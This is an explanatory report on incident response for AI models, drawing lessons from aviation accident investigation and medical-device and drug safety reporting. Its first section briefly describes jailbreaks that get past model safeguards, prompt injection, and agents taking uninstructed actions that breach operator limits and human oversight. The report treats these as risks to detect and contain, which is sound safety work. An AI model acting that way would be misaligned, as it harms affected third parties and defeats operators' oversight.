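# Incident response for AI models: disclosure, independent review and proportionate restriction

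## What an incident response procedure for an AI model has to do

Incident response for an AI model is the organised handling of a serious risk discovered after people have started using the model. Someone has to confirm the problem, limit the danger, tell the right people and decide when normal service can resume. One example is the suspension and return of Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, in June and July 2026.

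A deployed model is one that people outside its developer can use, through an app, a programming interface or downloaded files. It needs incident response even if it was tested before release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that tests miss some dangers and that a model can become more capable after release, when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. Besides the developer, a case may involve the cloud host (the company whose computers run the model), an outside researcher, a regulator, and third parties who are affected by the model but never chose to use it.

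### Flaws, near misses and incidents

A flaw is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that could lead to harm, whether or not it has yet. For example, a filter that refuses a request for malware in English but allows the same request in Welsh has a flaw from the day of release, even if nobody ever makes the request in Welsh.

A near miss is an event that caused no reportable harm but could foreseeably have done so. Apolitical describes one that the High Court in England recorded in July 2026. The Crown Prosecution Service's papers for an extradition case had cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The false citations were discovered before the main hearing and did not affect the outcome. The prosecutors said generative AI may have been the immediate source, but blamed the failure on inadequate checking.

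An incident is an event in which a model causes, enables or directly contributes to harm or to a breach of its limits. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* mentions campaigns in late 2025 in which state-sponsored attackers used AI tools for cyber espionage, and these count as incidents under this definition.

People in the field define "incident" differently, and each law narrows the term in its own way. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls potential danger a "hazard". Cybersecurity has an older and broader usage. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard US government guidance, uses a statutory definition that includes imminent threats. A security team would therefore count as incidents some events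 that an AI researcher would call near misses.

The definition of an incident determines which events people must report. A narrow definition misses early warnings, while a wide one produces too many unimportant reports. The usual compromise is a legal duty to report severe incidents and a voluntary channel for near misses. Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, favours voluntary channels for near misses, which benefits companies that would otherwise have to file the reports. But the idea also won support at a closed session of 36 experts, summarised by The Future Society, that included people from government and civil society.

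### Misuse, jailbreaks and agents acting alone

The most familiar source of risk is misuse, where someone asks a working model for help with a crime and gets it. The developer can often respond by closing that person's account.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Closing one account does little to stop it, since anyone who reads the trick on social media can repeat it. It may also work on other companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls flaws shared across companies' models "universal".

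An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages, with little supervision. In October 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies count the action as instructed.

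In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company calls that exclusion a blind spot. The distinction is useful to engineers, because a hijacked agent and one that misbehaves on its own need different repairs, but it makes no difference to the owner of the system that the agent broke into.

The categories also overlap. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separating attacks on an AI system from harm that people or malfunctions cause through it, but using a jailbreak to get help with a weapon falls under both.

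### The eight stages

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four parts, and the US agencies divide it into five. Using eight gives each decision its own stage.

| Stage | Decision | Who might take it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there a case to open? | The developer, on its own evidence or on a report from a cloud host, researcher or third party |
| Triage | How serious is it, and how fast must the response be? | The developer's response team |
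| Containment | What should stop now, before anyone knows the cause? | The developer's leadership; a cloud host, if its contract allows; a regulator with the legal power |
| Notification | Who needs to know at once, and how much? | The developer or cloud host; a regulator, for warnings to others |
| Independent review | Does the finding hold, and does the response fit it? | Outside researchers or a regulator's experts |
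| Mitigation | Which lasting repair, and what evidence will show that it works? | The developer, with the reviewers testing the result |
| Restoration | Has the case met the conditions for lifting the restriction? | Whoever imposed the restriction, on the reviewers' advice |
| Public explanation | What should the public hear, and when? | The developer or regulator, after consulting the finder and affected third parties |

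The order of these steps is a guide. Notification may have to begin during triage, and responders may have to return to containment because of what a review finds.

**Detection.** Developers monitor their own systems, but according to The Future Society, incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and litigation. Cloud hosts can compare activity across many customers, so they may notice an attack before any single customer does, as Nelson and colleagues point out. Outside researchers have trouble working out where to send a report, and they often have to report a jailbreak separately to each company whose models it affects. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

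**Triage.** An alert can be a real problem, a false alarm, or harmless activity the company had approved, such as a security test. For real problems, Microsoft recommends weighting severity by where the model operates, whom it affects and the kind of content involved. For example, a wrong drug dose is more serious in a hospital system than in a quiz game.

**Containment** comes before the investigation, because the harm continues while investigators work. Nelson and colleagues leave drastic steps, such as shutting down a critical service, to leadership, and advise customers to specify in the contract what a cloud provider may switch off on its own. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one machine may not stop an AI agent that has access to several tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Responders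 may also have to revoke the agent's credentials, such as passwords and digital keys.

**Notification.** A company can tell an authority because the law requires it, or warn its peers because the same flaw may affect them. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the two and cautions against rules under which an informal warning accidentally triggers a formal reporting duty. The concern is reasonable, because companies would respond to such rules by warning each other less. Affected third parties can wait a long time to be notified. According to an article in TechRadar, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach by its agents.

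The procedure must give access to the evidence to independent reviewers, whom the developer neither employs nor directs. Finding a body with both technical expertise and enforcement powers is hard. The Future Society describes government AI safety institutes that lack the powers and regulators that lack the expertise.

**Mitigation** replaces the emergency measures with a lasting repair. Some repairs are less complete than they appear. O'Brien and colleagues note that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability, so a new jailbreak may make that capability accessible again.

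The procedure has to set conditions for lifting a restriction, so that it doesn't end merely because someone has lost patience. In their voluntary October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. They also ask that senior leadership be satisfied with the risk. The agencies recommend outside auditors, but the company makes the final judgement.

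The same practices call for sharing details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". Publishing a working jailbreak before the repair would let anyone use it, but users cannot protect themselves if the company says nothing until the repair is finished. A company can often announce the restriction and its general reason first, then publish the technical details later.

### What agreement in advance adds

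A procedure should fix thresholds, deadlines and decision-makers before an incident occurs, because everyone involved will then have a stake in the outcome that can bias even honest judgement. The developer stands to lose revenue and reputation by withdrawing a model and, as O'Brien and colleagues add, may fall behind a less careful competitor. The researcher who found the flaw gets more credit if it looks serious. An official may expect more blame for a disaster than for a needless shutdown.

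O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a threshold for the threat that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar capabilities to design. The response is to hold an emergency meeting and limit access to safety-critical users, while everyone else returns to the previous generation of the model until the developer has dealt with the problem. People can still dispute what counts as demonstrable, but they can no longer use the quarter's sales as a reason to delay the restriction.

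The procedure also has to specify who may act. O'Brien and colleagues consider giving several people the power to stop a model, as on Toyota's production line, where any operator can pull a cord to pause work. Where people would be too slow, a filter can act automatically.

A reasonable objection to such procedures is that rules written in advance will miss unexpected incidents, which is why O'Brien and colleagues keep a manual route for cases below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and The Future Society finds that many organisations have response plans that nobody has tested. Probably the most serious worry is that a company that sets its own threshold can change it as soon as it becomes inconvenient, which a contract or law can prevent but a voluntary policy mostly can't.

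### Three questions of proportionality

A restriction is proportionate if it is no stricter than the risk and the available evidence require. This can be tested with three questions similar to those European courts ask about government measures: whether the restriction reduces the risk, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the harm it prevents justifies the burden it imposes.

The first question rules out symbolic measures. For example, banning a known attacker may stop that attacker, but it does little to prevent misuse of a jailbreak that thousands of people have read.

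For the second, responders need a range of options. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction:

- limits on particular users or groups;
- caps on how often people can use the model;
- limits on capabilities or features, such as a filter on outputs;
- limits on what people may use the model for;
- shutdown.

Milder options sometimes fail. In one invented scenario, a company considers keeping access open for trusted customers, realises that attackers could hack those customers' accounts, and withdraws the model altogether. But Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations which cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. A full suspension may be right on the first evening and excessive by the end of the week, once investigators have traced the fault to one feature.

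The third question calls for a rough calculation. If a restriction lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* from *p* to *q*, it avoids (*p* − *q*) × *H* on average, and it should do less damage than that. The damage can be large. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a shutdown may break the applications that depend on a model and, in some industries, lead to loss of life. Doing nothing also does damage, and Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out how much before an incident. In the first hours nobody will have good values for *p* or *q*. If *H* is a catastrophe, even a tiny probability will seem to justify any restriction, which is a good reason to demand evidence for the probability as well as the size of the harm.

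### What is peculiar to AI models

A model consists of weights, the numbers that its training produced. If the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, every request passes through those servers, so the developer can withdraw the hosted model in minutes. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models with published weights and exclude these models from their framework. The developer can still warn users, stop distributing new copies and help likely victims defend themselves. The most important decision comes before release, because the developer can do little to contain the model afterwards.

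A model's behaviour is also hard to reproduce. In ordinary software the same input triggers the same bug, so an engineer can show that a repair worked. Microsoft explains that a model may respond to the same prompt with a harmful output today and something different tomorrow. A reviewer therefore has to estimate how often the harmful output occurs. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, a reviewer who tries it 100 times has about a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.995 to the power of 100), so a few failed attempts to repeat a researcher's finding don't refute it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 200, the reviewer would need roughly 600 attempts without a dangerous answer, all on the same version of the model with the same settings.

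Finally, a flaw matters less if other available models offer the same capability. A user who loses access to one model can move to another, so *q* ends up close to *p* and the restriction achieves little but keeps all its drawbacks. This argument holds only if the alternative is as capable and as easy to use, which someone should test before relying on it. If several models share a universal jailbreak, it may be better for their developers to act together, because otherwise each can point to the others as a reason to do nothing. The argument also doesn't apply to most control incidents, because stopping an agent that is already inside someone else's system prevents harm whatever other models can do.

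## How aviation investigates accidents and grounds aircraft, 1974 to 2024

Two US agencies share the response to an air accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out what happened, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and can ground aircraft. People who propose a standing body to investigate AI incidents often have the NTSB in mind.

### An investigator outside the regulator

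Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In 1974 it decided to separate the NTSB from the department, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other". NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that the department's own rules and operations affect safety, so an accident may expose the department's mistakes. The separation took effect on 1 April 1975, according to FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*.

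The NTSB's board has five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. The board can neither write nor enforce air safety rules, so it mainly issues safety recommendations, which recipients may reject. It has issued more than 15,500 and closed more than 12,700 of them. Recipients carried out 82% of the closed recommendations, a high rate given that they were free to refuse. That rate doesn't measure how much safety improved.

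### What operators must report at once

US regulations define an aircraft accident as an event in a flight's operation that kills or seriously injures someone, or substantially damages the aircraft, between the time the first person boards and the time the last person leaves. Serious injuries include those that require a hospital stay of more than 48 hours. An "incident" is any other occurrence that affects or could affect safe operation, including near misses.

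eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires operators to notify the NTSB "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" of any accident, any overdue aircraft they believe has crashed, and 12 types of serious incident. These incidents include a flight control failure, a fire in flight, the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on a taxiway.

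The first notice contains only what the operator already knows, such as the aircraft's identity and position, the number of people hurt and any dangerous cargo. The operator files a written report on an accident within 10 days, but files one for a listed incident only if the NTSB asks.

The list specifies in advance many of the events that must be reported, so an airline doesn't have to judge whether losing its displays was serious enough, and it can't avoid reporting by deciding that it wasn't. But officials could write such specific triggers only because they had decades of failures to learn from, and they have amended the list four times since 1988.

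The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings, and its internal documents about the event. Before the NTSB takes custody, people may move wreckage only to free someone, prevent further damage or protect the public. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft faces up to 10 years in prison under the U.S. Code.

### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. It manages this by inviting companies and other organisations, such as the airline or the engine manufacturer, to take part as "parties", according to NTSB's *The Party System*. Only the FAA has a right to join an aviation investigation, and the NTSB chooses the other parties for their technical knowledge.

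The investigator-in-charge assigns the parties' engineers and other specialists to groups, each under an NTSB chair. Each group examines one aspect of the accident, and its members sign a shared set of notes. The chair then writes a factual report and asks the group's members to check it. NTSB staff then do the analysis without the parties, who may submit their own proposed findings. The board members decide on the probable cause at a public meeting where the parties cannot speak to them.

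Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which bars the party from withholding relevant information. Lawyers and people acting for insurers or claimants may not take part. A party may not brief journalists, because the NTSB insists on being the only public source on the investigation's progress. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) empowers NTSB investigators to enter property, seize records and subpoena evidence. They alone decide how and when evidence is tested, and their investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, except in cases of suspected crime.

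Manufacturers also learn about a defect early enough to start correcting it before the final report, which helps considerably when hundreds of aircraft share the failed part.

The company explaining the evidence to investigators may have caused the crash. In the judgment in *Chiron Corporation v. National Transportation Safety Board*, Edwards (1999) acknowledged that suspected companies often take part in investigations while victims do not. He explained that companies can supply valuable information and learn how to make their products safer. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a study by the research institute RAND, concluded that the system usually works well, but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. Keeping parties out of the analysis reduces this danger but does not remove it, because a manufacturer's engineers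 can still influence which facts the investigators notice.

An independent reviewer of an AI incident would also need the developer's help to understand the model, but may adopt the developer's explanation if they rely on that help too heavily. The NTSB accepts help from manufacturers when gathering facts, then reaches its conclusion alone.

### Why findings of cause stay out of damages suits

Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil action for damages over the accident. The rule dates from the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, before the NTSB existed. The *Chiron* case shows its purpose. On 5 September 1996 the cargo of Federal Express Flight 1406 caught fire. The crew made an emergency landing, but the fire destroyed the aircraft. Investigators suspected a DNA synthesizer that Chiron owned and PerSeptive had manufactured, and both companies joined the investigation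 as parties.

The companies believed that something else might have started the fire, so they asked for a list of the cargo. The NTSB refused, partly because Federal Express considered the list a trade secret. Federal Express was also suing the two companies, which feared that the NTSB's report would count against them and hoped to use the list to get it changed. The court dismissed their petition. Edwards explained that the report was inadmissible in that lawsuit anyway, and that admitting such reports would entangle the board in litigants' financial interests.

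The rule that keeps NTSB accident reports out of court could deprive victims of evidence, so since 1975 the NTSB has separated two documents. eCFR's *Definitions* distinguishes the board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigator's factual report, which litigants may use. The rule therefore protects only the NTSB's judgement about the cause, and a company still has to worry that the facts it supplies will reach a jury. That is one reason investigators need the power to demand evidence as well as a promise not to assign blame.

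### International deadlines for reports

Many accidents involve an aircraft built in one country, registered in another and flown over a third. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the common procedure for investigating them in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and other countries with a stake in it can send representatives. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from the airlines' trade association, also describes a consultation on the draft final report before it is published.

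The investigating country must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days, but may keep it confidential. It must send any information that directly affects safety as soon as it has it, as IFATCA's *Joint Position Paper* notes. It must publish the final report as soon as possible and "if possible, within twelve months", according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If it needs longer, it must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues found.

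Countries accepted these duties slowly. Publishing the final report became a recommended practice in 1979 and a binding standard only in 1994, according to an ICAO working paper. Anniversary statements became binding in 2010. Compliance remains poor. The airlines' association calculated that final reports were missing for 43% of commercial aviation accidents and incidents from 2018 to 2023, as FlightGlobal reported. The words "if possible" make it hard to prove that a country with a late report has broken the rule, whereas a missed anniversary statement is a clearer breach.

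### Confidential reports to NASA

Crashes are too rare for aviation to learn from them alone. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have reported smaller errors and dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It is run by NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which has no power over their licences. The FAA pays for most of the system, but NASA funds and appoints the director to ensure independence and confidentiality, according to a NASA briefing (2016).

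A report goes through the following steps:

1. A pilot who, for example, climbed through an assigned altitude describes the event on a NASA form.
2. At least two analysts read the report and identify the hazard. AOPA, a US pilots' association, describes seven categories that call for immediate action, which can lead to an alert to the FAA or someone else able to fix the problem.
3. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clarify the account.
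4. NASA removes the identifying details, returns the top strip of the form to the pilot as proof of reporting and destroys the original, as Boldmethod explains.
5. The anonymous version enters a database. Reviewers select about 7% of all reports for the public online version.

The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement action against the pilot unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record it but waives the fine or licence suspension. AOPA points out that pilots can qualify for the waiver even if the FAA knew about the error before they reported it.

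The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation found against them in the previous five years. They must prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the event, or of when they knew or should have known about it (NASA, 2021), and the returned strip provides that proof.

The system received its millionth report in March 2012 and had more than 1.3 million by May 2017, according to NASA (2017). Its director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the system had never violated a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. However, the reports were not the only evidence for the rule, because the NTSB had already blamed poor cockpit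 discipline for a fatal crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1974.

Nobody can calculate from these reports how many accidents the system has prevented. The FAA warns that people report only some events, that even senior pilots misjudge details such as how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence, and that some people report mainly to reduce their own blame. Reports may rise because flying has become more dangerous or because people trust the system more. The database is therefore a poor measure of how common a type of hazard is, though it is good at revealing that the hazard exists.

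Anyone copying aviation's reporting system for AI would have to decide who needs protection. In aviation, it is usually an individual who could lose a licence. An engineer at an AI company who fears dismissal is in a similar position. A company seeking protection for itself, however, has lawyers and may report early to avoid a penalty it deserves. The exclusions for deliberate violations and repeat offenders would therefore matter more for companies than for pilots.

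### Airworthiness directives

Before an aircraft type enters service, the FAA certifies its design. If the FAA later finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it issues a legally binding rule called an airworthiness directive. Nobody may operate an affected aircraft without complying with it.

The FAA can adjust the required action and the deadline. It might require an inspection every few hundred flights, a new part within a year, a limit on how crews fly the aircraft, or a repair before the next flight, which amounts to a grounding. An operator can propose another way to achieve acceptable safety, and the FAA often lets it fly an unrepaired aircraft to a place where mechanics can do the work.

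For less urgent problems, the FAA publishes a draft directive and invites comments before the directive takes effect. If waiting would be unsafe, it can issue the directive first and take comments afterwards. In the most urgent cases, it sends an emergency directive to owners and operators, who must comply once they receive it. The FAA can use this range of measures to answer the second question of proportionality, whether a milder restriction would be enough, but only if it understands the danger well enough to choose among them.

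### The 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had counteracted it.

The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual telling crews how to recognise and stop the unwanted movement. The directive didn't mention MCAS by name. The aircraft kept flying with the same software while Boeing worked on a correction.

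An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, if left uncorrected, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a future fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. The analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond properly. The public learned of it a year later, when a House of Representatives committee released it.

On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, or 144,000 aircraft-years in total, the FAA's estimate works out to about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service, so they flew for less than 145 aircraft-years in those 132 days. The expected number of crashes in that time was about 0.015, which means the chance of one was under 2%. The second crash was a strong reason to doubt the assumption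 about crews, though a single crash can't prove that an estimate was wrong.

The second flight also exposed a weakness in the instructions. According to the preliminary Ethiopian report, the crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, as instructed, but could not move the controls back by hand. After the motor's power returned, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That day the FAA still saw no basis for a grounding. It changed its position on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that suggested similarities between the flights. The delay can be criticised, although the FAA reasonably wanted evidence that the two crashes were connected. The FAA made its larger error in November, when it chose a mild restriction that relied on an optimistic guess about how people would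 behave under stress.

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA published its proposed changes for comment in August 2020 and lifted the order, with conditions, on 18 November 2020. New software had to compare readings from two sensors, activate only once per event and let pilots overpower it. Operators had to correct the routing of some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. Other regulators made their own decisions, and Europe's did not lift its grounding until January 2021.

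### The door plug, January 2024

A later 737 MAX grounding was much shorter. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug until operators had inspected them. Aircraft without the plug could keep flying.

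At first the FAA expected each inspection to take four to eight hours. It then asked for data from inspections of 40 aircraft before approving a method. On 24 January, 18 days after the grounding began, it approved detailed checks of the bolts, guide tracks and fittings, with repairs where necessary. Each aircraft could return to service once it passed, and Alaska Airlines resumed flights with the first of them on 26 January.

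The FAA ended the grounding before investigators had fully explained the accident. The NTSB's preliminary report, which found that four bolts had been missing from the plug, did not come out until 6 February. To restore service safely, the FAA needed only a reliable way to tell secure plugs from insecure ones. In the earlier case, no inspection could have separated safe aircraft from dangerous ones, because they all had the same faulty software.

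The investigation also showed that evidence can go missing even under strict rules. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident before anyone retrieved it. Boeing could not find records of its employees removing the plug at the factory. In June 2024 the NTSB penalised Boeing for sharing investigative information with journalists. Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information that investigators produced.

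### Recorders, wreckage and certified designs

Of aviation's investigative tools, the flight recorder has the closest counterpart in AI, because a company that hosts a model can log the requests, the outputs and, for an agent, each command it ran. These logs can be more complete than anything investigators recover from a crash, and reviewers can copy them without damaging them. But the company normally chooses what to record and when to delete it, and logs of conversations raise privacy problems that engine data do not. If someone runs downloaded weights on their own computer, the developer may have no log at all.

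In an AI incident, the equivalent of wreckage is the model as it was at the time, together with its instructions, filters and connected tools. AI investigators could have an advantage over crash investigators, because they can run an intact copy thousands of times. They lose that advantage if the developer replaces the model without keeping a copy. A rule like the one on preserving wreckage would therefore have to cover the whole setup as well as the weights. Even then, an agent that acted on live websites may encounter different pages when investigators run it again.

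The analogy between aviation and AI is weakest on certified designs. Boeing's approved drawings required four bolts to secure the door plug, so investigators could identify their absence as a defect. AI developers publish descriptions of how a model should behave, but no drawing specifies what each of its billions of weights should be, so inspectors can't find a flaw by comparing the weights with a design. Reviewers have to judge a repair by testing the model's behaviour, which makes it harder to confirm that most AI flaws have been fixed than it was for the door plug.

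Certification also has limits. The FAA certified the 737 MAX with MCAS, and investigators later found that the assumptions about pilots were wrong. Those pilots were trained professionals, and the FAA could reach them through their airlines within days. A developer that warned its users but left a dangerous model running would be relying on millions of untrained people, many of whom would never read the warning.

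## How medicine reports harm and restricts products, 1964 to the present

An air crash is obvious at once, but a medicine can injure people for years before anyone notices the connection. The patients are already ill, many of them take several medicines, and each doctor sees only a few cases. Medical regulators therefore collect reports of suspected harm from many doctors and often have to act before they know the cause.

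### From thalidomide to the Yellow Card

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in an estimated 10,000 or more babies. The company withdrew it from the West German market in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia independently suspected it of causing the malformations.

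At the time, a doctor with such a suspicion could do little more than tell the manufacturer or write to a medical journal. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first countries to set up voluntary reporting schemes, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, named after the colour of its form, began in 1964. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, launched its own voluntary programme, MedWatch, in 1993. Collecting and analysing such reports is called pharmacovigilance.

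### How analysts find a signal

A safety signal is evidence that a medicine may be causing a harm that nobody had linked to it. Some signals come from a few striking reports. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that many signals begin when one clinician decides that an event might be important.

Analysts also look for reactions that come up unusually often with one medicine. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

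PRR = (*a* / (*a* + *b*)) ÷ (*c* / (*c* + *d*))

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the medicine to the reaction, and *b* is the number of other reports about the medicine. The numbers *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other medicines. Suppose a new sedative has 500 reports, of which 20 mention liver failure (4%). Other medicines have 100,000 reports, of which 500 mention it (0.5%), so the ratio is 8. Under one widely used rule, a medicine gets a closer look if the ratio is at least 2, *a* is at least 3, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

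The ratio can be high even if the sedative doesn't damage the liver. Doctors may prefer it for patients whose livers are already failing, or a newspaper story may have prompted many reports. The ratio also doesn't measure the risk to each patient, because the database doesn't record how many people took the sedative without trouble. To test the suspicion, investigators check whether the symptoms began after the first dose and ended when the patient stopped taking the medicine, then compare people who took it with similar people who didn't. A company that hosts an AI model has an advantage because it can count all the requests as well as the harmful ones.

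### Deadlines for device makers

Doctors report to MedWatch voluntarily, but US law has required medical device manufacturers to report since December 1984. The table lists the deadlines from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* and the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
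| US manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or one the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| US importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| US hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
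| US manufacturer or importer | A correction or removal to reduce a health risk | FDA | 10 working days after starting it |
| EU manufacturer | Serious threat to public health | National authority | 2 days |
| EU manufacturer | Death or unexpected serious decline in health | National authority | 10 days |
| EU manufacturer | Any other serious incident | National authority | 15 days |

Under eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803*, the period for a 30-day report begins when any employee of the manufacturer has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, so a company can't gain time by leaving a complaint with a junior member of staff. In the EU, manufacturers must report immediately, with deadlines as outer limits, and can send an incomplete report first. MedDeviceGuide's *Adverse-Event Reporting Compared* describes the US system as unusual because it puts separate duties on manufacturers, importers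 and facilities such as hospitals.

The rule on malfunctions requires manufacturers to report some near misses. When a ventilator stops but a nurse notices in time, for example, the manufacturer must report the failure if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Hospitals may report malfunctions voluntarily. This division makes sense because the manufacturer receives complaints from many hospitals and can recognise a pattern. But the FDA receives between 2 and 4 million device reports a year, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, and manufacturers don't always comply with the duty to report. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a company had failed to report skin burns from its warming blankets.

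The rule on corrections and removals makes it harder for a company to repair a dangerous device quietly. The company's report must describe what happened, any injuries, how many devices are affected and who received them. If any of this information is unavailable, the company must explain why and say when it will provide it. The report doesn't count as an admission that the device hurt anyone. If the company decides that a repair doesn't need reporting, it must record its reasons and let the FDA inspect the record. A similar rule would be useful for safety repairs to AI models, because a developer can change a hosted model without users noticing.

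### From a warning to an ordered recall

The mildest formal step is usually a warning letter, in which the FDA tells a company that it has broken the rules and asks it to correct the problem. For medicines, the FDA can require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind in the official prescribing information, though doctors may still prescribe the medicine. Restricted distribution goes further by limiting who can prescribe, supply or receive the medicine, and often requires patients to have regular checks. A suspension stops sales while investigators find out more.

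A device recall can be a removal or a correction on the spot, so a software update for an insulin pump may count as a recall even though no patient hands the pump back. The FDA assigns each recall a class based on the hazard:

- **Class I:** a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. One example was a blood pump whose tube pierced the wall of the heart.
- **Class II:** possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm. Faulty packaging that let air reach artificial joints, which could make them wear out early, fell into this class.
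- **Class III:** harm is unlikely, as with breathing equipment that had the wrong expiry date on its packaging.

The class rates severity but doesn't determine what the company must do. The company plans how far down the supply chain to send warnings and whether to check that recipients have acted. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* sets out five levels of checking, from contacting every recipient to contacting none. The company can start the recall before the FDA assigns a class, which took an average of 32 working days for the most serious recalls in 2024.

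A company can tighten a recall as evidence arrives. In 2022 the FDA warned that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways, and two days later the manufacturer sent hospitals a safety notice about how to respond. The FDA classified the recall as Class I. In July 2024, after 77 complaints over four years, some involving deaths, the manufacturer told customers to stop using the tube and remove it. Perhaps the company should have done that earlier, but its original advice would have been reasonable if better handling had solved the problem.

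If a manufacturer refuses to act, the FDA can order a recall, but it must first find "a reasonable probability" that the device would cause serious, adverse health consequences or death. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, defines a reasonable probability as more likely than not. It does not count injuries as serious if they are temporary, reasonably reversible and not life-threatening.

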